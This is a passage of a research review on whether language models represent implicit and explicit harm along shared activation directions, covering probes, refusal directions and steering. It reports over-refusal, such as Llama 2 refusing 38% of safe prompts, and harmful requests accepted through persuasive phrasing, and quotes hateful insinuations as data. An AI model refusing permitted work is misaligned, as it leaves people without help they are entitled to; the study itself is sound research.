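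XSTest provides the prompts for the left-hand column. Röttger and colleagues designed it to test models' behaviour. They wrote 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figures of speech, video games and questions about history, then edited them slightly to make 200 unsafe ones. In 2023, the original Llama 2 chat model, with its default system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 22%. For example, it refused a question about where to buy a can of coke.

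XSTest also allows a fair comparison between a probe and a classifier that uses only the text, because the alarming words occur in both classes. Tsatsos trained both on some types of prompt and tested them on others. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. This suggests that activations contain information about harm that simple counts of words and letter sequences don't capture.

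The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound harmful. There the probes trained on XSTest scored 0.67 to 0.84, while the text-only classifier scored 0.64. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless but alarming prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that these probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

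Schwarz tested the same issue with pairs of requests on one topic, one harmful and one legitimate, which language models drafted and Schwarz reviewed by hand. On the main set of 70 pairs, the directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.86, down from over 0.99 on AdvBench and XSTest. Word-based classifiers trained on the same data fell further, from about 0.98 to 0.54–0.57, close to chance. The directions therefore captured something besides vocabulary.

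Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin 83–93% of the time. The AUROC was lower because it also compares requests from different pairs, and a harmless request on a very sensitive topic can score higher than a harmful one on a milder topic. At the cutoffs set on AdvBench, the directions flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests but also 69–99% of the harmless twins. A direction's score can therefore reflect what the user wants but still depend mostly on the topic.

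Much of this weakness comes from the training data and the fitting method. Schwarz also computed a difference-in-means direction from about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, correcting for how the activations vary. In the three models tested, this direction separated the twins with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97, although no twins were used to compute it. Classifiers trained on the twins did slightly better, at 0.98 to 0.995, but text-only classifiers trained in the same way reached 0.87 to 0.96 across Schwarz's four sets of pairs. Even carefully matched pairs evidently have consistent differences in wording, so a high score after training on them doesn't prove that a probe responds to meaning.

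*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a preregistered test of all four combinations of harmful or harmless content and alarming or non-alarming wording, with 120 existing prompts for each. In a logistic regression predicting whether the model refused, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming wording by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). The refusal direction was also closer to a direction for harmful content (cosine 0.34) than to one for surface wording (cosine 0.13).

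This is fairly good evidence that refusal depends more on content than on trigger words. However, all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones came from XSTest and Alpaca, so the effect of anything peculiar to AdvBench would look like an effect of harm.

Wording still has an effect of its own. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added an unrelated harm-related word to the end of 130 prompts that eight chat models had all answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. To see what the word did inside a model, they crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt p and word pair w, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harm word, just before the reply begins, and split the difference into four parts:

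D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the shift common to every prompt and word, A depends on the prompt, B depends on the word, and I is what remains. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for about 30% of the total squared length and B for 15%. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96 with μ. When Zhang and colleagues steered the models along their own versions of μ on the original prompts, refusals rose by 4 to 39 points. So quite different alarming words shift a model's internal state in much the same direction, and that direction affects its behaviour.

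The stray word may have changed the request's meaning as well as its wording, because the models may have interpreted it as part of the request. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues added some of the most potent words to harmless prompts, and 98.6% of the resulting refusals treated the word as something the user had asked about.

### The harmful but plain cell

Implicit harm belongs in the top-right cell, where the content is harmful and the wording is plain. Harmful requests are a poor substitute for it, because a request for help with insider trading may contain no word from a list of violent or criminal terms, but the offence is still part of its literal meaning. In the earlier insinuation, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the insult is in neither the words nor their literal meaning.

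Adding a term to the score makes the difference clear:

score = a·H + b·W + c·L

where L is 1 if the text states the harm literally. A slur-filled insult scores a + b + c, a plainly worded harmful request scores a + c, and an insinuation scores only a. Experiments on plainly worded requests can therefore show that a direction responds to more than trigger words, but they can't separate a from c. A direction might do well on all of them by detecting literal descriptions of crime, and still miss every insinuation.

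Researchers have filled the harmful but plain cell for hate speech in two ways. One test used overtly hateful tweets that GPT-4 had rewritten as insinuation. In the other, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston compared slur-free hate with harmless texts that resemble hate, which is close to the informative diagonal of the table. Both tests used finished detectors, and neither measured a direction in an unmodified model.

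To test this directly, researchers could fit the explicit direction on open abuse paired with harmless texts that contain the same offensive words, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. This pairing would remove much of the difference in vocabulary. They could then test how well the direction separates insinuations from harmless sentences with similar wording, and compare the result with a text-only classifier and random directions. If the direction did clearly better than both, it would be responding to something beyond offensive words and literal statements of harm. A failure would be harder to interpret, because even a direction that tracks meaning can't respond to an implication the model has not inferred.

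## Has the model worked out the implied harm?

A direction for explicit harm may score an insinuation as low as harmless text because the model inferred the insult but encoded it along another direction. This would be evidence against a shared direction. The score may also be low because the model never inferred the insult, so its activations contain nothing hostile to detect. That failure reflects the model's knowledge or reasoning, and doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction for explicit harm and for implied harm that it does infer.

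Transfer scores mix the two together. Suppose that a model infers the harm in a share q of the implicit texts, that these texts have an AUROC of A along the explicit direction, and that the rest score just like harmless ones. The AUROC is an average over the harmful examples, so for the whole set it is

AUROC = q·A + (1 − q)·½

With A = 0.95 and q = 0.4, this comes to 0.68. The direction works very well on the insinuations the model has inferred, but a researcher who saw only the 0.68 might conclude that it transfers rather badly.

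### Asking the model

We can check this by asking the model about each implicit text and repeating the transfer test on the texts it gets right. In the example, the AUROC should then rise to 0.95. It would stay at about 0.68 if the model had inferred the harm in every text but encoded it at an angle to the explicit direction.

A researcher can check whether a model got a text right by looking at its label or its explanation. Labels are easier to collect, but some will be right by accident. Suppose the model also flags 30% of the texts whose harm it hasn't inferred, perhaps because they mention a minority. Keeping only the correctly labelled texts would then retain the 40% whose harm it inferred and another 18% whose harm it didn't, and the AUROC would rise only to 0.81.

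Explaining why a post is hateful is a stricter test than labeling it. The Implicit Hate Corpus allows this test because it includes plain statements of what each tweet implies, which a model's explanations can be checked against. *HateXScore* (2026), a set of measures for the quality of such explanations, shows that they can be poor even when the labels are accurate. On explicit hate, Mistral 7B and the smallest Gemma model tested had competitive accuracy but often quoted irrelevant parts of a post or didn't connect the quotation to the verdict. On the implicit tweets, a 7B Qwen model had the best overall score among the open models because it reliably identified the target group, though its quotations were only moderately faithful.

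Even a perfect explanation shows only that the model can infer the harm when asked, and the activation being tested usually comes from a run without that question. Adding the question changes the computation, and a model that reasons in writing may infer the harm only partway through its answer. David and Fomin's experiments suggest that this could matter, since adding an instruction to the input improved their probes' ranking of prompts. Reading the activations both with and without the question would be safer.

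A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model failed to infer the harm. In tests by Proskurina and colleagues, guard models detected implicit hate less well than a simple classifier using the same models' activations. If a new probe trained on implicit texts clearly outperforms a classifier that uses only the words, the activations probably contain some information about the implied harm, whatever the model answers.

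The check also favours easy items, because the insinuations a model labels correctly are probably the less subtle ones. These may score higher on the explicit direction because their wording is closer to open abuse. To control for this, researchers would need to compare retained and discarded texts that are similarly implicit.

### What the model has to supply

Insinuations differ in what a reader must supply to understand them. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) divides comments into three categories by the information needed to judge them.

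| Category | What the model must supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Little beyond a well-known association | "Black people should just go back to the cotton fields." |
| Targeted | Facts connecting a clue, such as a place or an event, to a group | "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea," as an allusion to enslaved people thrown overboard |
| Context-dependent | The situation, and the speaker's attitude to it | "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." |

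A miss along the explicit direction means something different in each category. Most models can probably make the association in a shallow comment, so a miss there is fairly good evidence that the direction follows wording or that the model encodes implied harm elsewhere. The shallow example is arguably explicit anyway, since its literal meaning is demeaning. With a targeted comment, a researcher can test separately whether the model has the relevant fact. A context-dependent comment may not contain enough information for anyone to judge it. A friend could say the sentence about bravery sincerely, so it may be reasonable for a model to treat it as harmless.

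The boundaries between the categories are rough. Three experienced annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.62 on SBIC and 0.64 on the Implicit Hate Corpus. The categories also include harmless comments, so they describe how hard a comment is to judge rather than how hateful it is.

The team's system uses a different detection method for each category, and they swapped the methods to see how much the choice mattered. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with SBIC first and the Implicit Hate Corpus second. Both BERT versions were trained on only a few labelled comments.

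| Category | BERT, comment alone | BERT, comment plus GPT-4's explanation | GPT-4 with a guide to inferring context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 82 / 64 | 75 / 53 | 89 / 71 |
| Targeted | 67 / 60 | 84 / 81 | 82 / 73 |
| Context-dependent | 66 / 60 | 71 / 64 | 81 / 68 |

With GPT-4's explanations, BERT scored 17 to 21 points higher on targeted comments, but only four or five points higher on context-dependent ones, and lower on shallow ones. We would expect this pattern if targeted comments are hard mainly because BERT lacks a fact. But the gains can't all be attributed to the explanations, because that version of BERT also trained on its own predictions for the test comments. In addition, a trained classifier assigned the categories in this test, and it matched the human category labels for 81% of SBIC comments and 85% of those from the Implicit Hate Corpus.

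Replacing BERT with GPT-4 and its guide added seven points on shallow comments in both datasets. In the other categories, it added 15 points each on SBIC, but on the Implicit Hate Corpus it added 12 on targeted comments and only eight on context-dependent ones. So at least some of BERT's errors seem to be failures of inference that a stronger model can avoid.

### Detection as implicitness rises

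A finer scale comes from ImpScore, the 2024 metric of the distance between literal and intended meaning. It starts from a vector for the whole sentence. One learned matrix extracts a semantic part s from this vector, another extracts a pragmatic part, and a third maps the pragmatic part into the same space as s, giving p. The score is

I = 1 − cos(s, p)

which runs from 0 to 2. On held-out pairs, implicit sentences averaged 1.30 and explicit ones 0.51.

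Wang and colleagues used their ImpScore metric to sort hateful texts into eight bands by implicitness. They asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether each text was problematic, and ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the same texts. On ToxiGen and one other dataset, all three systems detected fewer of the texts as implicitness rose, and very few in the highest bands. On a third dataset, the two chat models improved again in the top band, where the sentences were unusually similar to one another.

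Wang and colleagues interpret the decline as a limit on the models' understanding of implicit language. This is plausible, but the test used only hateful texts, so its "accuracy" is recall at each system's own cutoff. A model could infer what a sentence implies and still not label it problematic because the insinuation is mild. The implicitness metric may also give longer sentences higher scores just for their length, because the implicit sentences in its training data averaged 110 characters and the explicit ones 67.

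The models are also two years old, and a search found no repeat of the experiment with newer ones. In Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's test, recent guard models did much better than an older toxicity classifier on hate speech without slurs, so the decline may well be less steep in newer models.

### Adding the background

If a model misses an insinuation because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should help. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, tested this on the Implicit Hate Corpus. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for background on each tweet, including relevant people, events and implied meanings, without telling it that the answer would go to a hate-speech detector. A sentence encoder turned the tweet and the background into vectors, which a small neural network used to classify the tweet.

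| Method | Macro-F1, hateful or not | Macro-F1, six implicit categories |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Background added to the end of the tweet | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Tweet and background encoded separately | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Background merged inside the encoder | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Tweet rewritten to include the background | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemini's own verdict on the tweet | 0.70 | 0.26 |

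The best method gained three points, which is a small improvement if missing background is the main obstacle. Adding background also caused new errors. With separate encoding, the classifier newly missed 158 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 187 harmless ones. Many of the missed tweets were short and openly hateful, and a long neutral description seems to have diluted the hostility. One of the harmless tweets warned people against becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, and the classifier flagged it once the background described the movement's ideology.

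The same problem would affect a test of the explicit direction. Gemini's background could include the tweet's implied meaning, and a detector that reads "this tweet implies that immigrants are criminals" doesn't have to infer it. A cleaner experiment would supply only facts, such as who the groypers are. The facts would go before the tweet, because a model that reads from left to right can't use later text when it computes the tweet's activations. The control would be a harmless tweet after the same facts. If the explicit direction's score rose for the insinuating tweet but not for the control, the direction probably missed the harm originally because the model hadn't inferred it.

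### Coded words

Coded terms are the simplest case of missing knowledge. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the private vocabulary of Incels, a misogynistic forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. In one Incels post, "roping" meant suicide and "going ER" meant committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama 3.3 translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as experiencing extreme distress or rage. Having misread the post, the model is very unlikely to have represented it as similar to open threats of murder, wherever it encodes threats.

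When de Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to define Incels terms without context, experts judged 44.7% of the definitions correct, compared with 90.3% when the prompt included ten example posts for each term. The longer prompt also named the forum and its ideology, so the posts may not account for the whole gain. Still, the model could work out most of the terms from how people used them, so it would be useful to test the explicit direction on the same post with and without such examples. But coded language isn't always hateful. Another post in the study only advises someone to exercise.

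A dog whistle is a harder kind of code because it has an ordinary meaning as well as a covert one. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) explains that the literal meaning gives the speaker plausible deniability, and tests whether GPT-3 can identify covert meanings. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) collects 16,550 examples from Reddit and the US Congress. One of its terms is "soy", which can refer to the bean or imply that someone is liberal and therefore weak and effeminate.

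Both studies examine models' answers, and searches turned up no study that probes activations for the two senses of a dog whistle. A straightforward test would be to average the activations at the word "soy" separately for coded and ordinary uses, subtract one average from the other, and see whether the difference points partly along the explicit harm direction. The word is the same in both uses, so it can't account for the difference, but the surrounding sentences could.

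### Irony

An explicit direction can miss the harm in an ironic insult even if the model has inferred that harm and encodes it along the same direction, because the positive words lower the score. In the earlier formula, a harmful text gains *a* units for its meaning and *b* units for alarming wording. Suppose that words of praise subtract *b* units, and that *a* and *b* are both 1. A neutral remark then scores 0, a sincere compliment scores −1, and an ironic insult scores 0 (+1 for the harm and −1 for the praise). The harm therefore shows up when the insult is compared with the sincere compliment, but not when it is compared with the neutral remark.

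In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for emotional tone while building a robot whose face moves with a language model's activations. To measure valence (how positive or negative something is), they averaged the vectors that the model uses to predict 50 very positive words and subtracted the average for 50 very negative words. They calibrated the readings on this axis to run from −1 to 1.

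They then wrote 200 matched triplets based on a sarcasm dataset. The sarcastic version described an unpleasant situation and quoted a positive remark. The sincere version quoted the same remark in a pleasant situation, and the literal version quoted a negative remark in the unpleasant situation.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the valence of the same positive word averaged 0.22 lower in the sarcastic version than in the sincere one. At the end of the sentence, the gap was 0.19, and the sarcastic and literal versions were within 0.15 of each other in 81.5% of triplets. Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results, with gaps of 0.16 at the word and 0.20 at the end. The activation at a word depends on the situation as well as on the word.

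These results don't establish that the models recognised sarcasm, because the sarcastic and literal versions share an unpleasant situation that could itself lower the valence of everything after it. A fourth version with a sincere kind remark in the same situation, such as a friend's consolation, would distinguish the two explanations. The axis also measures something narrower than "valence" suggests. It comes from the vectors used to predict words, so the reading mostly reflects whether the model is predicting positive or negative words next.

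Valence is also different from harm. News of a death is negative but attacks nobody, and a boast about the strength of the white race can be harmful even when its tone is cheerful. To test for harm, a researcher could build similar triplets from ironic insults, sincere compliments and open insults about the same group, and score them along the explicit direction. An ironic insult that scored well above the matching compliment would be much better evidence of a shared direction than a change in valence.

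Researchers also need to check that the model recognizes irony. *(RSA)^2* (2025) describes language models as biased towards literal readings and towards answers that repeat the speaker's words. Its test offers four options for what a speaker meant: the ironic meaning, the literal meaning, a decoy that shares words with the remark, and an unrelated statement. Fifty scenarios are rewritten to make the literal meaning correct, so a model that always picks the ironic meaning gets them wrong.

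### How late the inference comes

The choice of layer matters too, because a model may complete an inference only after many layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) tested which layers handle sentiment in the smallest GPT-2 model. Hatua copied activations between paired sentences, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on a sentiment classifier at the end. Hatua concludes that early layers detect the sentiment of individual words and that the last four integrate context, including sarcasm.

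This is weak evidence about sarcasm. The two versions in each sarcastic pair differed only in the strength of a word, such as "amazing" or "decent" weather, so the experiment never compared a sarcastic remark with a sincere one. Swapping strongly positive words for strongly negative ones also had its largest effect in the last layer, which feeds directly into the classifier.

A study of rhetorical questions in much larger models provides better evidence. Yao and colleagues found that the difference in means separated rhetorical from genuine questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65 in the early layers and about 0.8 in deeper ones. Proskurina and colleagues' models exited later for SBIC posts than for HateXplain posts, which is consistent with this, though their other datasets didn't follow the pattern. An explicit direction taken from an early layer might therefore fail on an insinuation that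 the model works out only in later layers.

Even in a late layer, a probe can separate examples well without finding the implied meaning. When Yao and colleagues applied their Twitter direction to Reddit comments, the second-ranked passage contained genuine requests for clarification, and apparently scored highly because it contained many questions.

### When training weakens the inference

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report a case in which safety training seems to have made a model worse at noticing implied harm. They studied implicit bias, meaning stereotyped associations in a model's own answers. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which the model's developers had trained further to behave acceptably.

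In the explicit prompts, the model rated how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet. In the implicit prompts, it paired the words itself. The table gives the share of answers that linked "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons. An unbiased model would score near 0% on the explicit prompts and near 50% on the implicit ones, because there it has to choose a pairing.

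| Prompts | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model's implicit figure fell to 38.5%. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, about the same as without clarification. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model interprets the words as colours when their meaning is ambiguous, so it never activates the concept of race that would have made it cautious.

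In a test on the smaller Llama 3 8B, the activations for "black" and "white" were taken from the implicit prompts and inserted into a question asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. The race-blind score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous words, favouring colour, and −0.345 on the names, favouring race, so it could represent race when the text made race obvious. The base model scored −0.022 on the ambiguous words, favouring neither reading.

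To test whether this affects behaviour, the team replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". The aligned 8B model's implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms lowered the bias further, to 42.4%.

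The intervention supports the claim that representing race reduces the bias, but recognising race can't be enough to make the aligned 8B model cautious. The internal evidence comes from that model, which gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, where race was unmistakable, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Sun and colleagues also count any pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, so some of the pairings may reflect the ordinary symbolism of black and white as colours.

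None of this measures whether a model recognises somebody else's insinuation, but recognition could depend on the same step. One hateful comment in Wang, Tao and colleagues' study invites the reader to look at a neighbourhood's crime rate "since they moved in". If a chat model represents "they" only as new neighbours, it has not inferred a slur on an ethnic group, so it cannot encode one along any direction, including the explicit one. A researcher who finds that the explicit direction misses such comments in a chat model should also test the base model, using a direction fitted in that model. If the direction works there, the chat model's further training may have weakened the inference or changed where the model encodes it. Naming the group in the chat model's prompt would help to distinguish these two explanations, provided harmless comments naming the same group serve as the control.

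## Recognising harm and refusing it

In a chat model, a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests can reflect both the model's recognition of harm and its tendency to refuse. Researchers have named the resulting direction after either one. The refusal direction in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, is the average last-token activation for 450 AdvBench prompts minus the average for 450 Alpaca prompts. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions came from the same two datasets.

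Implicit and explicit harm could share a signal for recognising harm but not one for refusing it, or the reverse. A chat model might recognise the insult in a sly joke about immigrants and write the joke anyway. It might also refuse a request just because the request mentions a minority, without recognising any insult.

Suppose that in two toy models, the refusal signal r is three times as strong as any harm signal. The first model refuses both explicit and implicit harm but represents them along perpendicular directions, e and i. The second represents both along a single direction, h, but refuses only explicit harm. The directions e, i and h are all perpendicular to r.

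| Model | Explicit difference in means | Implicit difference in means | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate harm signals, refuses both kinds | 3r + e | 3r + i | 0.90 |
| One harm signal, refuses only explicit harm | 3r + h | h | 0.32 |

The first model represents the two kinds of harm separately and the second represents them together, but a researcher who looked only at the cosines would conclude the opposite. A shared refusal signal might also partly explain why Maruyama and Pace saw fine-tuning move hate speech closer to the general harm direction.

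### Reading a prompt at two positions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that adding one direction to a chat model's activations made it refuse harmless instructions. Replies counted as refusals if they contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so the result doesn't show whether the added direction made the model treat the instruction as harmful or only made it produce such phrases.

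Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two signals by reading each prompt at two positions. The first is the last token of the user's instruction, and the second is the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. The model has processed the full instruction by both points.

The team studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They first located two reference groups, the harmful instructions that a model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted. Harm and refusal coincide in these groups, so the informative cases are the harmful instructions that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused.

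| Type of mistake | Closest group at the last instruction token | Closest group at the last token of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless instruction, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations therefore seem to group by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's decision at the second. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second grouping could still reflect harmfulness if the model misjudged how harmful these particular instructions were and acted on that misjudgement.

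Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. Their refusal direction runs from accepted to refused prompts at the last token of the input. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.16, for GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. *HARC* (2026) reports that the angle also varies by layer and is widest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

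These angles are weak evidence on their own, because two ways of reading the same prompts can give directions 73° apart. Stronger evidence would be that the two directions have different effects.

### The reply inversion task

Refusal rates can't reveal such a difference, because steering harmless instructions along either direction makes the models refuse them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite replies. They told the model what a user wanted to do, asked whether this could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that recognises harm should therefore answer "Certainly", whereas a refusal might begin with "No".

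The table shows the typical answers. The team added the harmfulness direction for the harmless request and subtracted it for the harmful one. They added the refusal direction for both.

| What the user wants | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Steering along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

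The harmfulness direction can't be just a refusal direction, because a direction that only made the model decline would not produce "Certainly". The refusal direction's result for the cake request is less informative, since the model answers "No" even without steering. The bomb request is a better test because the refusal direction did change the answer there, though not by making the request seem more harmful.

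When Zhao and colleagues described the work in a forum post, a reader questioned whether these answers were refusals. In the earlier steering experiment, "refusal rate" meant the share of replies containing stock refusal phrases, but in this task it meant the share of "No" answers. The reader argued that a model that says "No" has still answered the question, so the refusal direction might have failed to produce a true refusal.

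The lead author confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers. On this account, the "refusal direction" is named for its function, which is to make the model produce whatever words express refusal in the context. The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt didn't request "Certainly" or "No". Zhao expected the model to decline in some cases and answer something like "No" in others.

The objection does not weaken the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction. But it is still unclear whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or only makes certain words more likely. If it only makes certain words more likely, a refusal direction shared by explicit and implicit harm would be even weaker evidence that they share a representation of harm.

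### One refusal for many harms

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is plausible, since a model has many kinds of harm to recognise but can respond to all of them with the same refusal. It could represent slurs and stereotypes quite differently and still refuse both in the same way, so a shared refusal signal would not show that explicit and implicit harm share a representation.

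Models represent refusal fairly uniformly across harmful requests, but less uniformly across refusals of all kinds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B, a Google chat model, each from a different set of prompts. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The hate speech direction had similarities of only 0.42 to 0.56 with the directions for requests declined for reasons unrelated to safety, such as missing information or a task the model can't perform.

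Nevertheless, strong steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse almost everything, including harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions affect how a model refuses much more than whether it refuses. The directions had similar effects on refusal rates partly because the steering was strong. With weaker steering, the four directions unrelated to safety made Gemma refuse 38–40% of harmless prompts, while the other seven made it refuse 56–82%.

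The reason for a refusal can also affect its wording. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared a model's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about its hidden instructions. They fitted a direction for each, and the two were about 75° apart. When they added a difference-in-means direction for harmful requests while the model responded to questions about its hidden instructions, it usually still refused. However, phrases about harm, danger and illegality, along with stock refusals such as "I cannot provide", rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with less than 2.2 when they added random directions.

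The change in wording is large compared with the control, but the 75° angle is much less reliable. Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction on ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where almost any two small sets of prompts can be separated perfectly.

An activation can also contain both a uniform refusal signal and detailed information about harm. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the activation at the last prompt token, which supplies the method's refusal score, could also be used to distinguish ten categories of harm. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 for harassment to 0.97 for identity-based hate. Every prompt in this test was harmful, so a signal that only separated harmful from harmless prompts could not have produced these scores.

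Cross-lingual studies offer the closest analogy to implicit harm, because translation changes a request's wording but keeps its meaning. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction from one language works in others. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which English and several Indian languages share a harm axis, but the model refuses unevenly across languages. The change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to that axis, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer.

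Similarly, the model might detect implicit harm along the usual axis but refuse it less often. The analogy is limited, though, because a translated request for a weapon is still explicit, so the model doesn't have to infer the harm. The harm signal was also fairly weak even at its best layer, where harmful and harmless prompts were 0.95 standard deviations apart (an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed).

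### Harmless requests that models refuse

If a refusal direction represented only the decision to refuse, it should be the same for harmful requests and for harmless ones that the model refuses by mistake. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The activations for wrongly refused prompts stayed close to those for other prompts with the same task and did not cluster with those for refused harmful prompts.

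The team also computed a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of this set a single direction could capture. The last column gives the cosine between the overall directions for the two kinds of refusal, where the paper reports it.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 47% | 0.67 |
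| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 75% | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74% | 67% | 0.90 |

Only Llama shows a strong contrast. In Gemma-3, the model's mistaken refusals lie along nearly the same direction as its justified ones.

In Gemma-2, by contrast, Joad and colleagues found almost no overlap between the usual refusal direction (refused harmful prompts minus answered harmless ones) and the difference between harmless prompts the model refused and harmless prompts it answered. The cosine was about 0.10, or 0.39 when they computed the usual direction from XSTest. They conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and isn't a generic refusal axis.

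This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the last token before the reply, refused harmless prompts resemble refused harmful ones. The studies used different models and prompts, and wrongly refused prompts are scarce, so it is too early to say which result is right. But a direction labelled "refusal" may substantially reflect harmfulness, even when researchers measure it at that token.

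Maskey and colleagues also found that the rate of wrongful refusal depends on the task. In a larger set of prompts, Llama wrongly refused 37% of the translation prompts and 28% of the sentiment prompts, but under 2% of those asking it to label parts of speech. This affects any study of hate speech in a chat model, because the researcher has to turn each tweet into a request before the model has anything to refuse, and the choice of task can change the refusal signal. Studies therefore need to use the same task for explicit and implicit tweets, or a difference between tasks could look like a difference between kinds of harm.

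### Measuring both signals on implicit harm

A search found no study that measures both the recognition signal and the refusal signal on implicit harm. The closest is *Knowing without Acting* (2026), which separates an axis for recognising harm from one for refusing and includes tests on ambiguous prompts.

Researchers could run the missing experiment by fitting a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction on explicit harm, each at its own position. They could then score implicitly harmful texts along both directions and compare them with matched harmless texts in the same task. There are four possible outcomes.

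| Harmfulness score | Refusal score | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Raised | The model represents implicit harm at least partly along the explicit direction, and it tends to refuse such texts |
| Raised | Not raised | The model recognises the harm in the same way but doesn't treat it as a reason to decline |
| Not raised | Raised | The model tends to refuse for some other reason, or it represents implied harm along a different direction that also leads to refusal |
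| Not raised | Not raised | The model hasn't inferred the harm, or it represents the harm elsewhere and doesn't act on it |

In the second case, a study that measured only refusal would wrongly conclude that implicit harm shares no representation with explicit harm. Zhao and colleagues' results make this outcome plausible. They report that a detector built from the harmfulness groupings in Qwen2 recognised 75% of the harmful requests that the model had accepted because of persuasive phrasing, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A low refusal score can also be appropriate, for example when a user wants a hateful post translated to report it.

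The third case would cause the opposite error, since the refusal score alone would wrongly suggest a shared representation. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) attributes both missed harm and mistaken refusals to models' reliance on surface wording. Such a model might refuse an insinuating text because the text names a minority, without inferring the insult. It should then give a similar refusal score to a harmless text that names the same group, so comparing the matched texts would help detect this error.

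The fourth case is the hardest to interpret. If a new probe trained on implicit texts clearly outperformed a classifier that used only the words, the model would probably be representing implied harm along a different direction from explicit harm.

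## Do interventions transfer?

Steering tests whether a direction influences what the model writes, which a probe can't show. To test transfer, a researcher builds a vector from one dataset, adds it to the model's activations while the model continues prompts from a second dataset, and compares the effect with that of a vector built from the second dataset.

### Steering with a borrowed vector

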